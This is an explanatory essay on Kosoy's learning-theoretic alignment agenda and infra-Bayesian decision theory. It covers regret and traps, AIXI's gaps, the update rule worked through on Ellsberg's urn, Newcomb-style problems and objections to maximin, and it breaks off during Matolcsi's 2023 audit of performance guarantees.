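# Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda: a highly mathematical alignment programme and the problem of judging it

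## What the programme is trying to build, and why it starts from learning theory

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough for researchers to prove a given AI design safe under stated assumptions. Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018. According to the podcast AXRP, which interviewed her in 2021, she had come to alignment research around 2016 after more than 15 years in software engineering. She now leads a small, largely grant-funded group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a pitch for a third researcher, she wrote that the theory should eventually let people prove that alignment methods work "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

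Infra-Bayesianism is the best-known part of the agenda, and people often mistake it for the whole. It is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. Diffractor and Vanessa announced it in August 2020, after five months of joint work, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Vanessa is Kosoy, and the alignment writer adamShimi identifies Diffractor as the pen name of Alexander Appel. Almost all the ideas and theorems came from Kosoy, while Appel filled in the proofs and wrote the text. The confusion between infra-Bayesianism and the whole agenda was one of Kosoy's reasons for writing a status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, in April 2023. In it, Kosoy (2023) remarked that without the rest of the agenda it is not even clear why infra-Bayesianism has anything to do with alignment.

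Her model for what a theory could deliver is cryptography. A cryptographer proves a protocol secure within a mathematical model, often on the strength of a well-supported conjecture, and the proof is no help against a user who picks a birthday as a password. A proof that an AI design is aligned would have the same standing. It would move the doubt to the assumptions of the model, where people can check them one at a time, perhaps with help from physics or cognitive science. Without a proof, the doubt stays spread along a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or may hide an assumption nobody wrote down. Kosoy does not think experiments can replace this work, because without a theory it is hard to know whether a result will hold at another scale or for another architecture. (Whether the theorems bear on the neural networks that companies actually train is a dispute of its own.)

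She also defines the project broadly, arguing that any basic question about intelligent agency is relevant to alignment, even if nobody can point to the specific failure that answering it would prevent. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that we do not understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has that aspect, we have built something whose workings we cannot explain, and it is probably unaligned. The argument depends mostly on this second claim. But engineers ran steam engines for a century before anyone had thermodynamics, so ignorance of principles does not always ruin a design. Kosoy would have to reply that very few possible designs are aligned, and that one that is only nearly aligned still fails.

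### Learning, regret and traps

Learning theory studies what an algorithm can learn and how much data it needs. The agenda starts there because it concerns agents that do not know their world in advance. The standard definitions below follow *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025). It is part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that Appel and Kosoy now recommend to newcomers instead of their own.

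An agent acts, receives an observation, acts again, and so on without end. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after any history. Brittany Gelb's example is a bird in front of three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird cannot see. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history, so the policy has an expected total reward in that environment. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

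The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a *hypothesis class*, the set of environments it considers possible, and a *prior*, which gives each of them a probability before any evidence comes in. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it earns the most on average over the prior. *Regret* is a different yardstick. Write V(π, μ) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and π\* for the best policy for someone who knew μ from the start. Then

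Regret(π, μ) = V(π\*, μ) − V(π, μ).

A hypothesis class is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The limit matters because the bird has to waste some steps on bad levers while it learns, and that waste becomes negligible only if the future counts nearly as much as the present.

Some classes are not learnable at all, as Gelb shows with a two-world example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In one world, going left on the first move leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and going right leads to hell, with a reward of 0 for ever. In the other world, left and right are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p in one world and p in the other. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least a half in at least one of the worlds, however patient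 the agent is. The agent can find out which world it is in only by making the irreversible move, and an action of this kind is called a *trap*.

A prior gives the agent an optimal policy but does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the agent gives the left-is-heaven world a probability of 0.4 and its mirror image 0.6. The Bayes-optimal policy goes right, earns 0.6 on average, and suffers the maximum regret if the less likely world is the real one. Gelb shows that if a learnable class is countable and the prior gives every member some weight, Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. This result does not apply when traps make the class unlearnable. Traps are common wherever there are other agents, since other agents remember what one did to them. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls traps a big open question and adds that infra-Bayesianism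 does not try to answer it.

This matters to alignment researchers because a bound on regret is a guarantee of performance. If the reward expresses what people actually want, the bound is to that extent also a guarantee of alignment. Much depends on that assumption, and part of the agenda is about justifying it.

### AIXI and five open problems

The agenda starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, meaning every world that some computer program could simulate. Its prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. AIXI updates this prior on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy considers AIXI simplistic but thinks it has the right ingredients, and in the status report she organises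 the foundational part of the agenda around five flaws in it or gaps in our understanding of it.

AIXI is uncomputable, while real agents have limited time and memory. Restricting the prior to programs that run quickly usually yields an agent that is computable but would take far too long to run. Near-optimal behaviour takes a reasonable amount of computation for some known priors, such as those over worlds with a small number of states. But these worlds must contain no traps and are far too simple to describe reality, and most of the priors don't incorporate Occam's razor. If traps are allowed, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy for a small number of deterministic hypotheses is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

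The next problem is the one closest to learning theory. AIXI does well on average over an enormous collection of possible worlds, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in the one we live in. Kosoy wants a guarantee of good performance in each particular environment, which statisticians call a frequentist guarantee. Part of her case is that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet the same brains could also design rockets. She takes this as a hint of some general guarantee behind intelligence. The inference is suggestive at best, because evolution tried a great many priors and may have kept one that happens to suit this universe.

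Traps are one obstacle to such guarantees, and guessing games are another. In one such game, a terminal rewards the agent only for typing the right string of n binary digits, and resets after every wrong attempt. No mistake is irreversible, and the world takes only about n digits to describe, but the agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to find the password. So even in worlds without traps, the agent can't achieve the regret bound one would naively hope for, in which the loss grows as a modest power of the amount there is to learn. The remaining obstacle is nonrealizability, discussed more fully below.

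AIXI also limits what an agent can value, because its reward depends only on its own observations. A person can care how many people suffer from malaria without ever meeting one of them. One could replace the quantity the agent cares about with its expected value given what the agent sees, but that value is an average over many possible universes, so a guarantee about it is not a guarantee about the universe the agent is in. And because two agents see different things, this approach provides no shared basis for saying that their preferences agree.

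A related fault is that AIXI applies Occam's razor to descriptions of its own inputs and outputs. Physicists call a theory simple because its equations for particles or fields are simple, even though the equations for the colours at each point on somebody's retina would be extremely complicated. AIXI in effect assumes a privileged place in the universe for itself, which Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege.

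The last problem is to work out whether a system is an agent and, if so, what its goal is. This is necessary for learning a person's values, or for noticing that a training process has accidentally produced an agent. AIXI addresses the reverse question of what an ideal agent would do, given a goal. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a score for the intelligence of any policy, but the score depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language and takes the goal as given. Inferring the goal from behaviour is also difficult, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way.

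### Worlds that do not fit inside the agent

A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class, and *nonrealizable* otherwise. Bayesian reasoning has strong theorems for the realizable case. If the prior gives the true environment any weight, the agent's predictions come to match what happens, at least along the course of action it follows. These theorems do not apply when the prior gives the true environment no weight.

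The harm this does varies, as Gelb shows in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) with a forecaster watching coin flips. The forecaster assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Laplace. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable summary. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear in the next run, and each stretch of bad forecasts is longer than the one before.

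Adding the offending pattern to the hypothesis class would fix either case, but an agent that does its own computing cannot add every pattern. It has to work out the predictions of many hypotheses, so each one must take less computation to run than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents more complex still, so it takes more computation to run than the agent. Self-reference causes the same problem, because an agent that is told what it is about to do can do the opposite. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since every hypothesis they hold takes little computation to run. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, has this problem. Its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so its hypothesis class does not include a world containing a second AIXI.

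A reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate any of them. Suppose an agent must learn which of two functions it is dealing with. One gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can submit a network in which every point is linked to every other, and the answer will show which function it is. Kosoy granted the point but called such cases contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that a hypothesis class that people could write down in practice, and that an agent could feasibly learn, would contain an exact description of the real universe. This is a judgement, not a theorem, but it is hard to see what a counterexample would look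 like.

Learning theorists have a rich theory of the nonrealizable case for classification and forecasting, but far less for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change what happens next. Infra-Bayesianism was meant to fill that gap.

### Two agents, each modelling the other

The difficulty is greatest when the environment contains another agent as capable as the first. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes. Game theorists know this as the *grain of truth* problem, after a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They showed that if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains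 the best responses to beliefs over that class.

Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any beliefs over the class. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game is repeated forever, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some set round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class loses this property. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) call this failure typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

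Leike and colleagues' own solution gives every agent access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could use the oracle to find out which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such borderline cases, here with even odds. Leike and colleagues used it to build a class that contains all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal responses to them. Traps are still a problem, because in an unknown world a Bayes-optimal agent may avoid a risky action for ever and never find out that its prior was wrong. The convergence result therefore covers agents that use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from one's current beliefs and acting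 on it for a while. Such agents explore enough to learn, but they sometimes take the risky action.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not quite stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied one, but Kosoy's complaint about the earlier work also applies to their solution. There are many reflective oracles, and the agents must all use the same one, as if somebody had coordinated their designs in advance, which is not the case for strangers who meet in the real world.

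People outside the agenda are still working on the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. It shows that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another, again using reflective oracles. An agent of this kind can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose.

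All three papers enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the truth. Infra-Bayesianism does not require the class to contain the truth. Kosoy's example on AXRP is a world made of an endless string of bits, in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow no rule that a computer could reproduce. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the bits, including those it cannot get right. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify every second bit and leave the rest open, so it is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one.

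## Updating a set of probabilities: the 2020 construction

In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, a distribution is given by one number, the probability of rain, and a credal set is an interval of these numbers, such as 0.3 to 0.45. For the string in which every second bit is 0, the credal set contains every distribution that gives those zeros probability 1, including ones that no computer could calculate.

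The agent has *Knightian uncertainty* about which member of the set is true, meaning it has no grounds for assigning probabilities to the members. Assigning them anyway would defeat the purpose of using a set because, as Kosoy pointed out on AXRP, a weighted average of the members is a single distribution.

Without weights, the agent needs another way to compare its options. Let f be a payoff, a number for each possible outcome, and write μ(f) for the expected payoff under the distribution μ. The *worst-case value* of f is

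E(f) = the minimum of μ(f) over all μ in the credal set.

Under the *maximin rule*, the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. The worst-case value is the lowest expected payoff across the distributions in the set, not the payoff of the worst outcome. If the agent is certain that a coin is fair, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of one half, even though the coin may land tails. Kosoy uses the minimum because it guarantees an expected payoff of at least E(f) if the true distribution is in the set. A rule based on the best case would not guarantee this.

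### An urn that reverses the agent's preference

Problems arise when the agent learns something, as an example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If someone draws a ball, the probability of red is 1/3, the probability of black is some number p between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − p. The probability distributions for all these values of p form a credal set.

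One bet pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow. Its expected payoff is 1 − p, so its worst-case value is 1/3, when all 60 unknown balls are black. A second bet pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, and its expected payoff is 2/3 whatever p is. A maximin agent therefore prefers the second bet.

The agent now learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and keep the resulting set. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The red-or-yellow bet can now win only on red, so its worst-case value is 1/3, while the black-or-yellow bet can win only on black, so its worst-case value is 0. The agent therefore prefers the red-or-yellow bet, reversing its earlier preference, although both bets would have paid the same on a yellow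 ball.

A bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose the agent holds the red-or-yellow bet. Before the draw, it will pay 0.1 to exchange this bet for black-or-yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, it will pay another 0.1 to change back, which leaves it with its original bet and 0.2 poorer. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so the agent is 0.1 poorer than if it had kept its original bet.

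The agent lacks *dynamic consistency*, so the plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best after an observation. An agent can avoid this by fixing its whole policy in advance and never updating, but then it has to plan for every possible history before it acts.

### The a-measure and the update rule

Separate updating discards two pieces of information. The first is how well each distribution predicted the observation. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, one distribution gave the observed event a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, yet the two have equal standing after separate updating. The natural remedy is to skip the step in which Bayes' rule scales the remaining probabilities back up to 1, so that each distribution keeps a weight equal to the probability it gave the observed event.

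This does not solve the problem in the urn example. The unscaled weights after "not yellow" are 1/3 for red and p for black, so the worst-case values are still 1/3 and 0. Weighting each distribution by the probability it assigned to the observation can even make matters worse. A distribution that assigned a low probability now has a small weight, so all its payoffs are small, and the minimum tends to fall on the distribution that the evidence counts against.

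Separate updating still leaves out the payoff the agent would have received if things had gone differently. For the black-or-yellow bet, the minimum after updating falls on an urn with no black balls. But that urn has 60 yellow balls, so the calculation omits a 2/3 chance of winning on yellow.

The 2020 construction therefore adds a constant to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the formulas for a finite number of outcomes. An *a-measure* is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant, neither of them negative. It assigns to a payoff f the value

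λμ(f) + b.

The "a" stands for affine, the mathematical term for a linear function plus a constant. An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set of a-measures that meets some further conditions, and its worst-case value E(f) is the minimum of λμ(f) + b over the set. One condition fixes the scale, so that a payoff of 0 in every outcome is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every outcome is worth 1. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0, and Kosoy and Appel call it crisp. (They also admit measures with some negative weights, provided that b is large enough to compensate, but these appear only in intermediate steps of the proofs.)

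To update, the agent needs to know what it observed and what it would have earned otherwise. Let L equal 1 on outcomes compatible with the observation and 0 on the rest, and let g be the agent's payoff in each outcome. Each a-measure then changes as follows:

(λμ, b) becomes (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The agent first restricts each distribution to the observed branch without scaling it back up. It then adds the expected payoff from the excluded branches to that distribution's constant. Finally, it rescales the whole set at once, so that payoffs of 0 and 1 again have the values 0 and 1.

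In the urn, each distribution starts with λ = 1 and b = 0. After updating on "not yellow", it has weight 1/3 on red, weight p on black and a constant b = 2/3 − p, because both bets pay 1 on yellow. The red-or-yellow bet is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, with a minimum of 1/3. The black-or-yellow bet is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3 for every p. The final rescaling changes nothing, because the smallest constant is already 0 and a payoff of 1 in every outcome is worth 1.

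| Bet | Before the draw | After "not yellow", updating each distribution separately | After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 if black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The calculation needs only the two extreme urns, the one with no black balls and the one with 60. Aryal and colleagues note that the update is linear before rescaling, so it creates no new corners, and a program can store an infradistribution as a list of its corners.

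### What the rule guarantees and what it costs

One line of algebra shows why the rule works in general. After the update and before rescaling, an a-measure assigns a payoff f the value λμ(Lf) + λμ((1 − L)g) + b. The original a-measure assigned the same value to the plan of receiving f in the observed branch and g everywhere else, so the minimum over the set is the same before and after the update. Rescaling only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it cannot change which option ranks highest. Diffractor and Vanessa proved dynamic consistency in this sense for policies over many steps.

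Bayes' rule is the special case in which the set contains a single distribution μ. The excluded branches then add the same constant to every option, and rescaling removes it, leaving the ordinary conditional expectation μ(Lf)/μ(L). This is why a Bayesian can ignore the branches that did not happen. With several distributions, the constant differs from one distribution to the next, so it does not cancel.

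The drawback is that the updated belief depends on what the agent wants. Suppose that yellow pays nothing and the agent is choosing between a bet on red and a bet on black. Before the draw these are worth 1/3 and 0, so it prefers red, and it still does after learning that the ball is not yellow. The agent in the table, for whom yellow pays 1, gets the same evidence about the same urn but prefers black. Two Bayesian agents with the same prior and the same evidence have the same beliefs whatever their goals, but two agents that use infradistributions may not. The constant also depends on the agent's plans for situations that did not arise, so the agent has to work out what those plans would have earned.

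An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows this dependence on plans. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the copying environment, it earns 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In the reversing environment, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. Always saying "tails" earns an average of 0.5 in the copying environment and 0.75 in the reversing one, while naming the side it sees earns 1 and 0.25. To maximise its worst-case average, an agent that cannot randomise should therefore always say "tails".

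The coin then shows heads, which both environments made equally likely. An agent that updates each environment separately is now indifferent, since either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps the value of its plan for tails, which was 0.5 in the copying environment and 0.25 in the reversing one. With these constants included, "heads" has a worst-case value of 0.25 and "tails" has 0.5, as it did at the start.

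One reader doubted that the agent should follow its earlier judgement, since its past self knew less. Suppose saying "heads" earns 0.1 instead of 0 when the coin shows heads in the reversing environment. Always saying "tails" is still the better plan, by 0.5 to 0.3. But an agent that considers only its current situation will say "heads", which earns at least 0.1, while "tails" may earn nothing.

Kosoy replied that one can ask the same of a Bayesian, whose prior is also subjective and who could also decide to ignore it. An agent that wants its later selves to act well by its current judgment needs a consistent rule, and performance guarantees in learning theory are stated relative to the prior. She allowed an exception for an agent that has since had more time to compute, and whose earlier self would have trusted its later reasoning more. Her reply defends the rule as a tool for designing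 learners, but it does not show that a person who considers only the present situation is irrational, and the mathematics probably cannot show that.

### What was already known

Most of these ingredients are older than infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with helping, in 1980, to establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent belief. They cite a 1991 treatise by the statistician Peter Walley as a standard foundation for the field of imprecise probability. They also point to robust reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans for the least favourable of several possible models of its environment. Kosoy said on AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea.

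The update rule was not new either. Kosoy has said that it is equivalent to one the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1993, although they described beliefs as rankings of actions and did not use a-measures. She considers the new contribution of infra-Bayesianism to be its combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, and the results that follow. She has also doubted that a good update rule was necessary, since good learning algorithms seem to matter more in practice. The early posts can therefore mislead readers about the contribution, because they present the need for an update rule as the reason for going beyond credal sets.

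Kosoy and Appel did add a second way to describe an infradistribution, as a rule that assigns a value to every payoff rather than as a set. This rule is linear for an ordinary probability distribution but concave for an infradistribution, which means that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their separate values. In the urn example, bets on black alone and on yellow alone are each worth 0, but half a bet on each is worth 1/3. A duality theorem makes the two descriptions interchangeable. Kosoy finds the concave rule more elegant, and economists use similar rules to model aversion to risk.

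### Newcomb's problem

Besides nonrealizable worlds, Kosoy wanted the theory to handle worlds that contain a predictor of the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A perfect predictor, usually called Omega, has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action causes. It recommends taking both boxes, since the money is already in place. *Evidential decision theory* uses the expected payoff given that one takes the action, and recommends taking only the opaque box.

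The problem does not fit the usual definition of an environment, because Omega responds to the agent's whole policy, including actions the agent has not yet taken. Diffractor and Vanessa instead write a separate environment for each policy Omega might have predicted, with that prediction built in. They put all these environments into one set, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which prediction Omega made.

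This alone gives the wrong answer. The worst case for taking one box is that Omega predicted two, which leaves the agent with nothing, while taking both guarantees $1,000. So Diffractor and Vanessa add a rule that the agent receives unlimited reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever acts against the built-in prediction. Taking one box now earns $1 million if Omega predicted one box and unlimited reward if it predicted two, so its worst case is $1 million. Taking both earns unlimited reward if Omega predicted one box and $1,000 if it predicted two, so its worst case is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and the worst case is never one in which Omega's prediction is wrong. Aryal and colleagues have since seen a simulated agent make the same choice.

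No observation will contradict the rule, absurd as it sounds, because Omega is never wrong. Kosoy at first considered it ad hoc. Later she and Appel noticed that if an action leads to an empty set of distributions, the minimum over that set is infinite by convention, so the unlimited reward for an impossible event follows from the mathematics. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's series, builds on this idea. Its distributions may add up to less than 1, and the missing weight is the probability of a logical contradiction. Outcomes carry losses between 0 and 1, the worst case is the highest expected loss, and missing weight contributes no loss. The expected loss is then 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both.

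A reader of another explanation of infra-Bayesianism objected that this is just a familiar idea in disguise, since an evidential decision theorist who gives zero credence to worlds in which Omega is wrong will also take one box. The objection is correct for Newcomb's problem, and the explanation's author conceded it. But infra-Bayesianism and evidential decision theory differ in problems where the agent learns something before it acts.

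In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing. But once the coin lands heads, paying just loses the agent $100, and both evidential and causal decision theory recommend refusing.

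The infra-Bayesian agent pays because of the constant in the a-measure. In the environment where Omega predicted payment, the constant is $5,000, half of the $10,000 from the tails branch. Paying costs half of $100, which leaves $4,950. In the environment where Omega predicted refusal, paying would contradict the prediction, so that environment does not affect the minimum. By the same reasoning, refusing is worth $0. Without the constant, paying would be worth −$50, and the agent would refuse.

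Evidential decision theory also fails at *XOR blackmail*, in which a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter demanding $1,000. The letter states that either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not, and the blackmailer sends it only if this is true. Once the owner has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying does not change the chance of termites, so a policy of paying has an expected cost of $10,990, against $10,000 for refusing. The infra-Bayesian model reproduces these figures, on its scale of losses, and the agent refuses.

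So the objection is right about the unlimited reward, which only encodes that Omega doesn't make mistakes. The difference from evidential decision theory comes from judging whole policies from the starting point, and the update rule preserves that judgement. Judging policies this way is the main idea of *updateless decision theory*, an earlier proposal from alignment researchers. Kosoy considers that it had no full mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

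The method can fail when both boxes are transparent. Suppose that Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. The set still includes an environment in which Omega predicted otherwise and left the box empty. An agent in that environment never sees a full box, so it cannot prove the prediction false, and the unlimited reward for doing so does not rule the environment out. In the worst case the agent gets at most $1,000, whatever it would have done with a full box, so it has no reason to adopt the better policy.

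Kosoy and Appel call the condition that fails here *pseudocausality*. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem that connects the optimal policy in the infra-Bayesian model with the optimal policy in the original problem when this condition holds. Noise can also restore the condition. If Omega occasionally fills the box at random, the agent has some chance of seeing it full and proving a prediction wrong, and even a tiny chance of unlimited reward is enough. Kosoy suggested on AXRP that the agent could add the noise itself by sometimes acting at random, as learning algorithms often do, but she called this fix "a little hacky".

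Unlimited reward has the drawback of ruling out randomised policies, since an agent that tossed a coin would have some chance of contradicting any prediction and so an infinite expected reward. Diffractor and Vanessa also describe a version in which a false prediction earns only the maximum ordinary reward from then on. This version is mathematically cleaner and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems, because a bounded reward with a very small probability may not outweigh the harm that a wrong prediction does.

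### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Many readers first object that nobody should make decisions by maximin. One wrote that in the worst case he would have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet he does not choose his policies with that in mind. Another imagined an agent that understands all of physics except one particle. The agent would assume that the particle was an adversary, and might blow up the laboratory to be safe.

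Kosoy's answer is that the agent takes the minimum only within a hypothesis. It has many hypotheses, each of them a credal set or an infradistribution, and an ordinary prior over them. If hypothesis i has prior weight wᵢ and gives a payoff the worst-case value Eᵢ(f), the overall value is

w₁E₁(f) + w₂E₂(f) + …

Some of these hypotheses put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent can learn that such a hypothesis holds and plan accordingly, just as a Bayesian would. In Kosoy's words, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst "only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable".

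A hypothesis under which every action has the same value also has no effect on an agent's choice, however low that value is. Suppose an agent is choosing between two levers and gives 5% weight to the hypothesis that anything might happen, including a meteor strike that kills it whichever lever it pulls. If the levers are worth 0.6 and 0.5 under the other 95%, and this hypothesis adds 0 to each, their totals are 0.57 and 0.475, so the agent still chooses the better one.

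The reader who had raised the meteor pointed out that some actions keep their value even then, such as saying goodbye to one's family. Appel agreed that if the agent had full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, with both possibilities inside one hypothesis, it would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. If the meteor belongs to a separate hypothesis with a small weight, the agent will call its parents only if calling them sacrifices little value in the world where nothing happens.

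This answers the charge as long as the modeller has chosen both the prior and the sets well. Another reader imagined a hypothesis in which an adversary grows stronger with the amount of energy in the universe, so the agent benefits from burning energy before the adversary can use it. By Appel's calculation, the agent behaves normally if the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, times what the agent would lose by burning energy under it, exceeds the weight of the adversarial hypothesis, times what the agent would gain. The comparison is sensible, but its result depends on the weights. Appel noted that AIXI is just as sensitive to its prior. Infra-Bayesian agents are therefore no more paranoid than their priors make them, though carelessly chosen sets can also make them go wrong, a risk that Bayesian agents don't have.

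The maximin rule can also be challenged because the minimum may not be the only choice that works. A reader noticed that the agent gets the same result in Newcomb's problem if it considers the best case instead and a false prediction earns unlimited punishment, and Kosoy agreed. The success with Newcomb's problem is therefore no argument for maximin, and the case for it rests on the worst-case guarantee it provides. Kosoy also considered minimax regret, in which the agent minimises its largest possible regret, but said that this reduces to maximin if the hypotheses are allowed to depend on the agent's goals.

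A floor is useful only if it is high enough, which depends on how much each hypothesis leaves open. Suppose an agent can't model some of the bits it sees but suspects they are 1 slightly more often than 0. A hypothesis that leaves those bits completely open will never support a bet on them. Appel's answer was to add a more specific hypothesis, so that the agent bets occasionally and stops if it keeps losing.

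More specific hypotheses do not always help. Suppose an adversary chooses a coin's bias once, at the start, and the agent has to predict the flips. The agent can estimate the bias from past flips and will do well in the long run. If the adversary may choose a new bias before every flip, past flips carry no information about the next one, and no strategy helps. Both hypotheses are sets of distributions and obey the update rule, but only the first gives the agent something to learn. Appel called finding out which hypotheses allow an agent to converge on optimal behaviour "a big unstudied problem".

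## What an infra-Bayesian learner is guaranteed: a 2023 audit

David Matolcsi took up Appel's question in 2023 as a scholar in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. His *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* asks what the theorems promise about an agent in a world it has not fully modelled, and whether infra-Bayesianism promises more than classical learning theory. He took the theorems from textbooks and from Kosoy's writings, but devised his own examples to find the limits of infra-Bayesian learning. (He kept his general doubts about the programme for a separate, less technical review.)

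### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

A *bandit* is an environment in which the probability of each observation depends only on the agent's latest action, as with a row of slot machines. Suppose an agent's hypothesis class contains only bandits, and the agent can choose X, which incurs no loss, or Y, which incurs a loss of 1 every time. The observations add no loss in either case, so the agent should always play X.

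Suppose a policy starts with Y, keeps playing Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks. It plays Y twice on average if each observation is a fair coin flip, and no more than about 2.2 times on average in any other bandit. So few plays make almost no difference to a patient agent, so the policy's regret goes to zero in every bandit and it counts as having learned the class. But in a world where the observations really do alternate, it plays Y forever and has the highest possible regret.

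A little noise in the world doesn't help. Matolcsi describes a looser version of the policy that still plays Y after 10,000 observations if there have been no more than 100 repeats, which is also very unlikely in a bandit.

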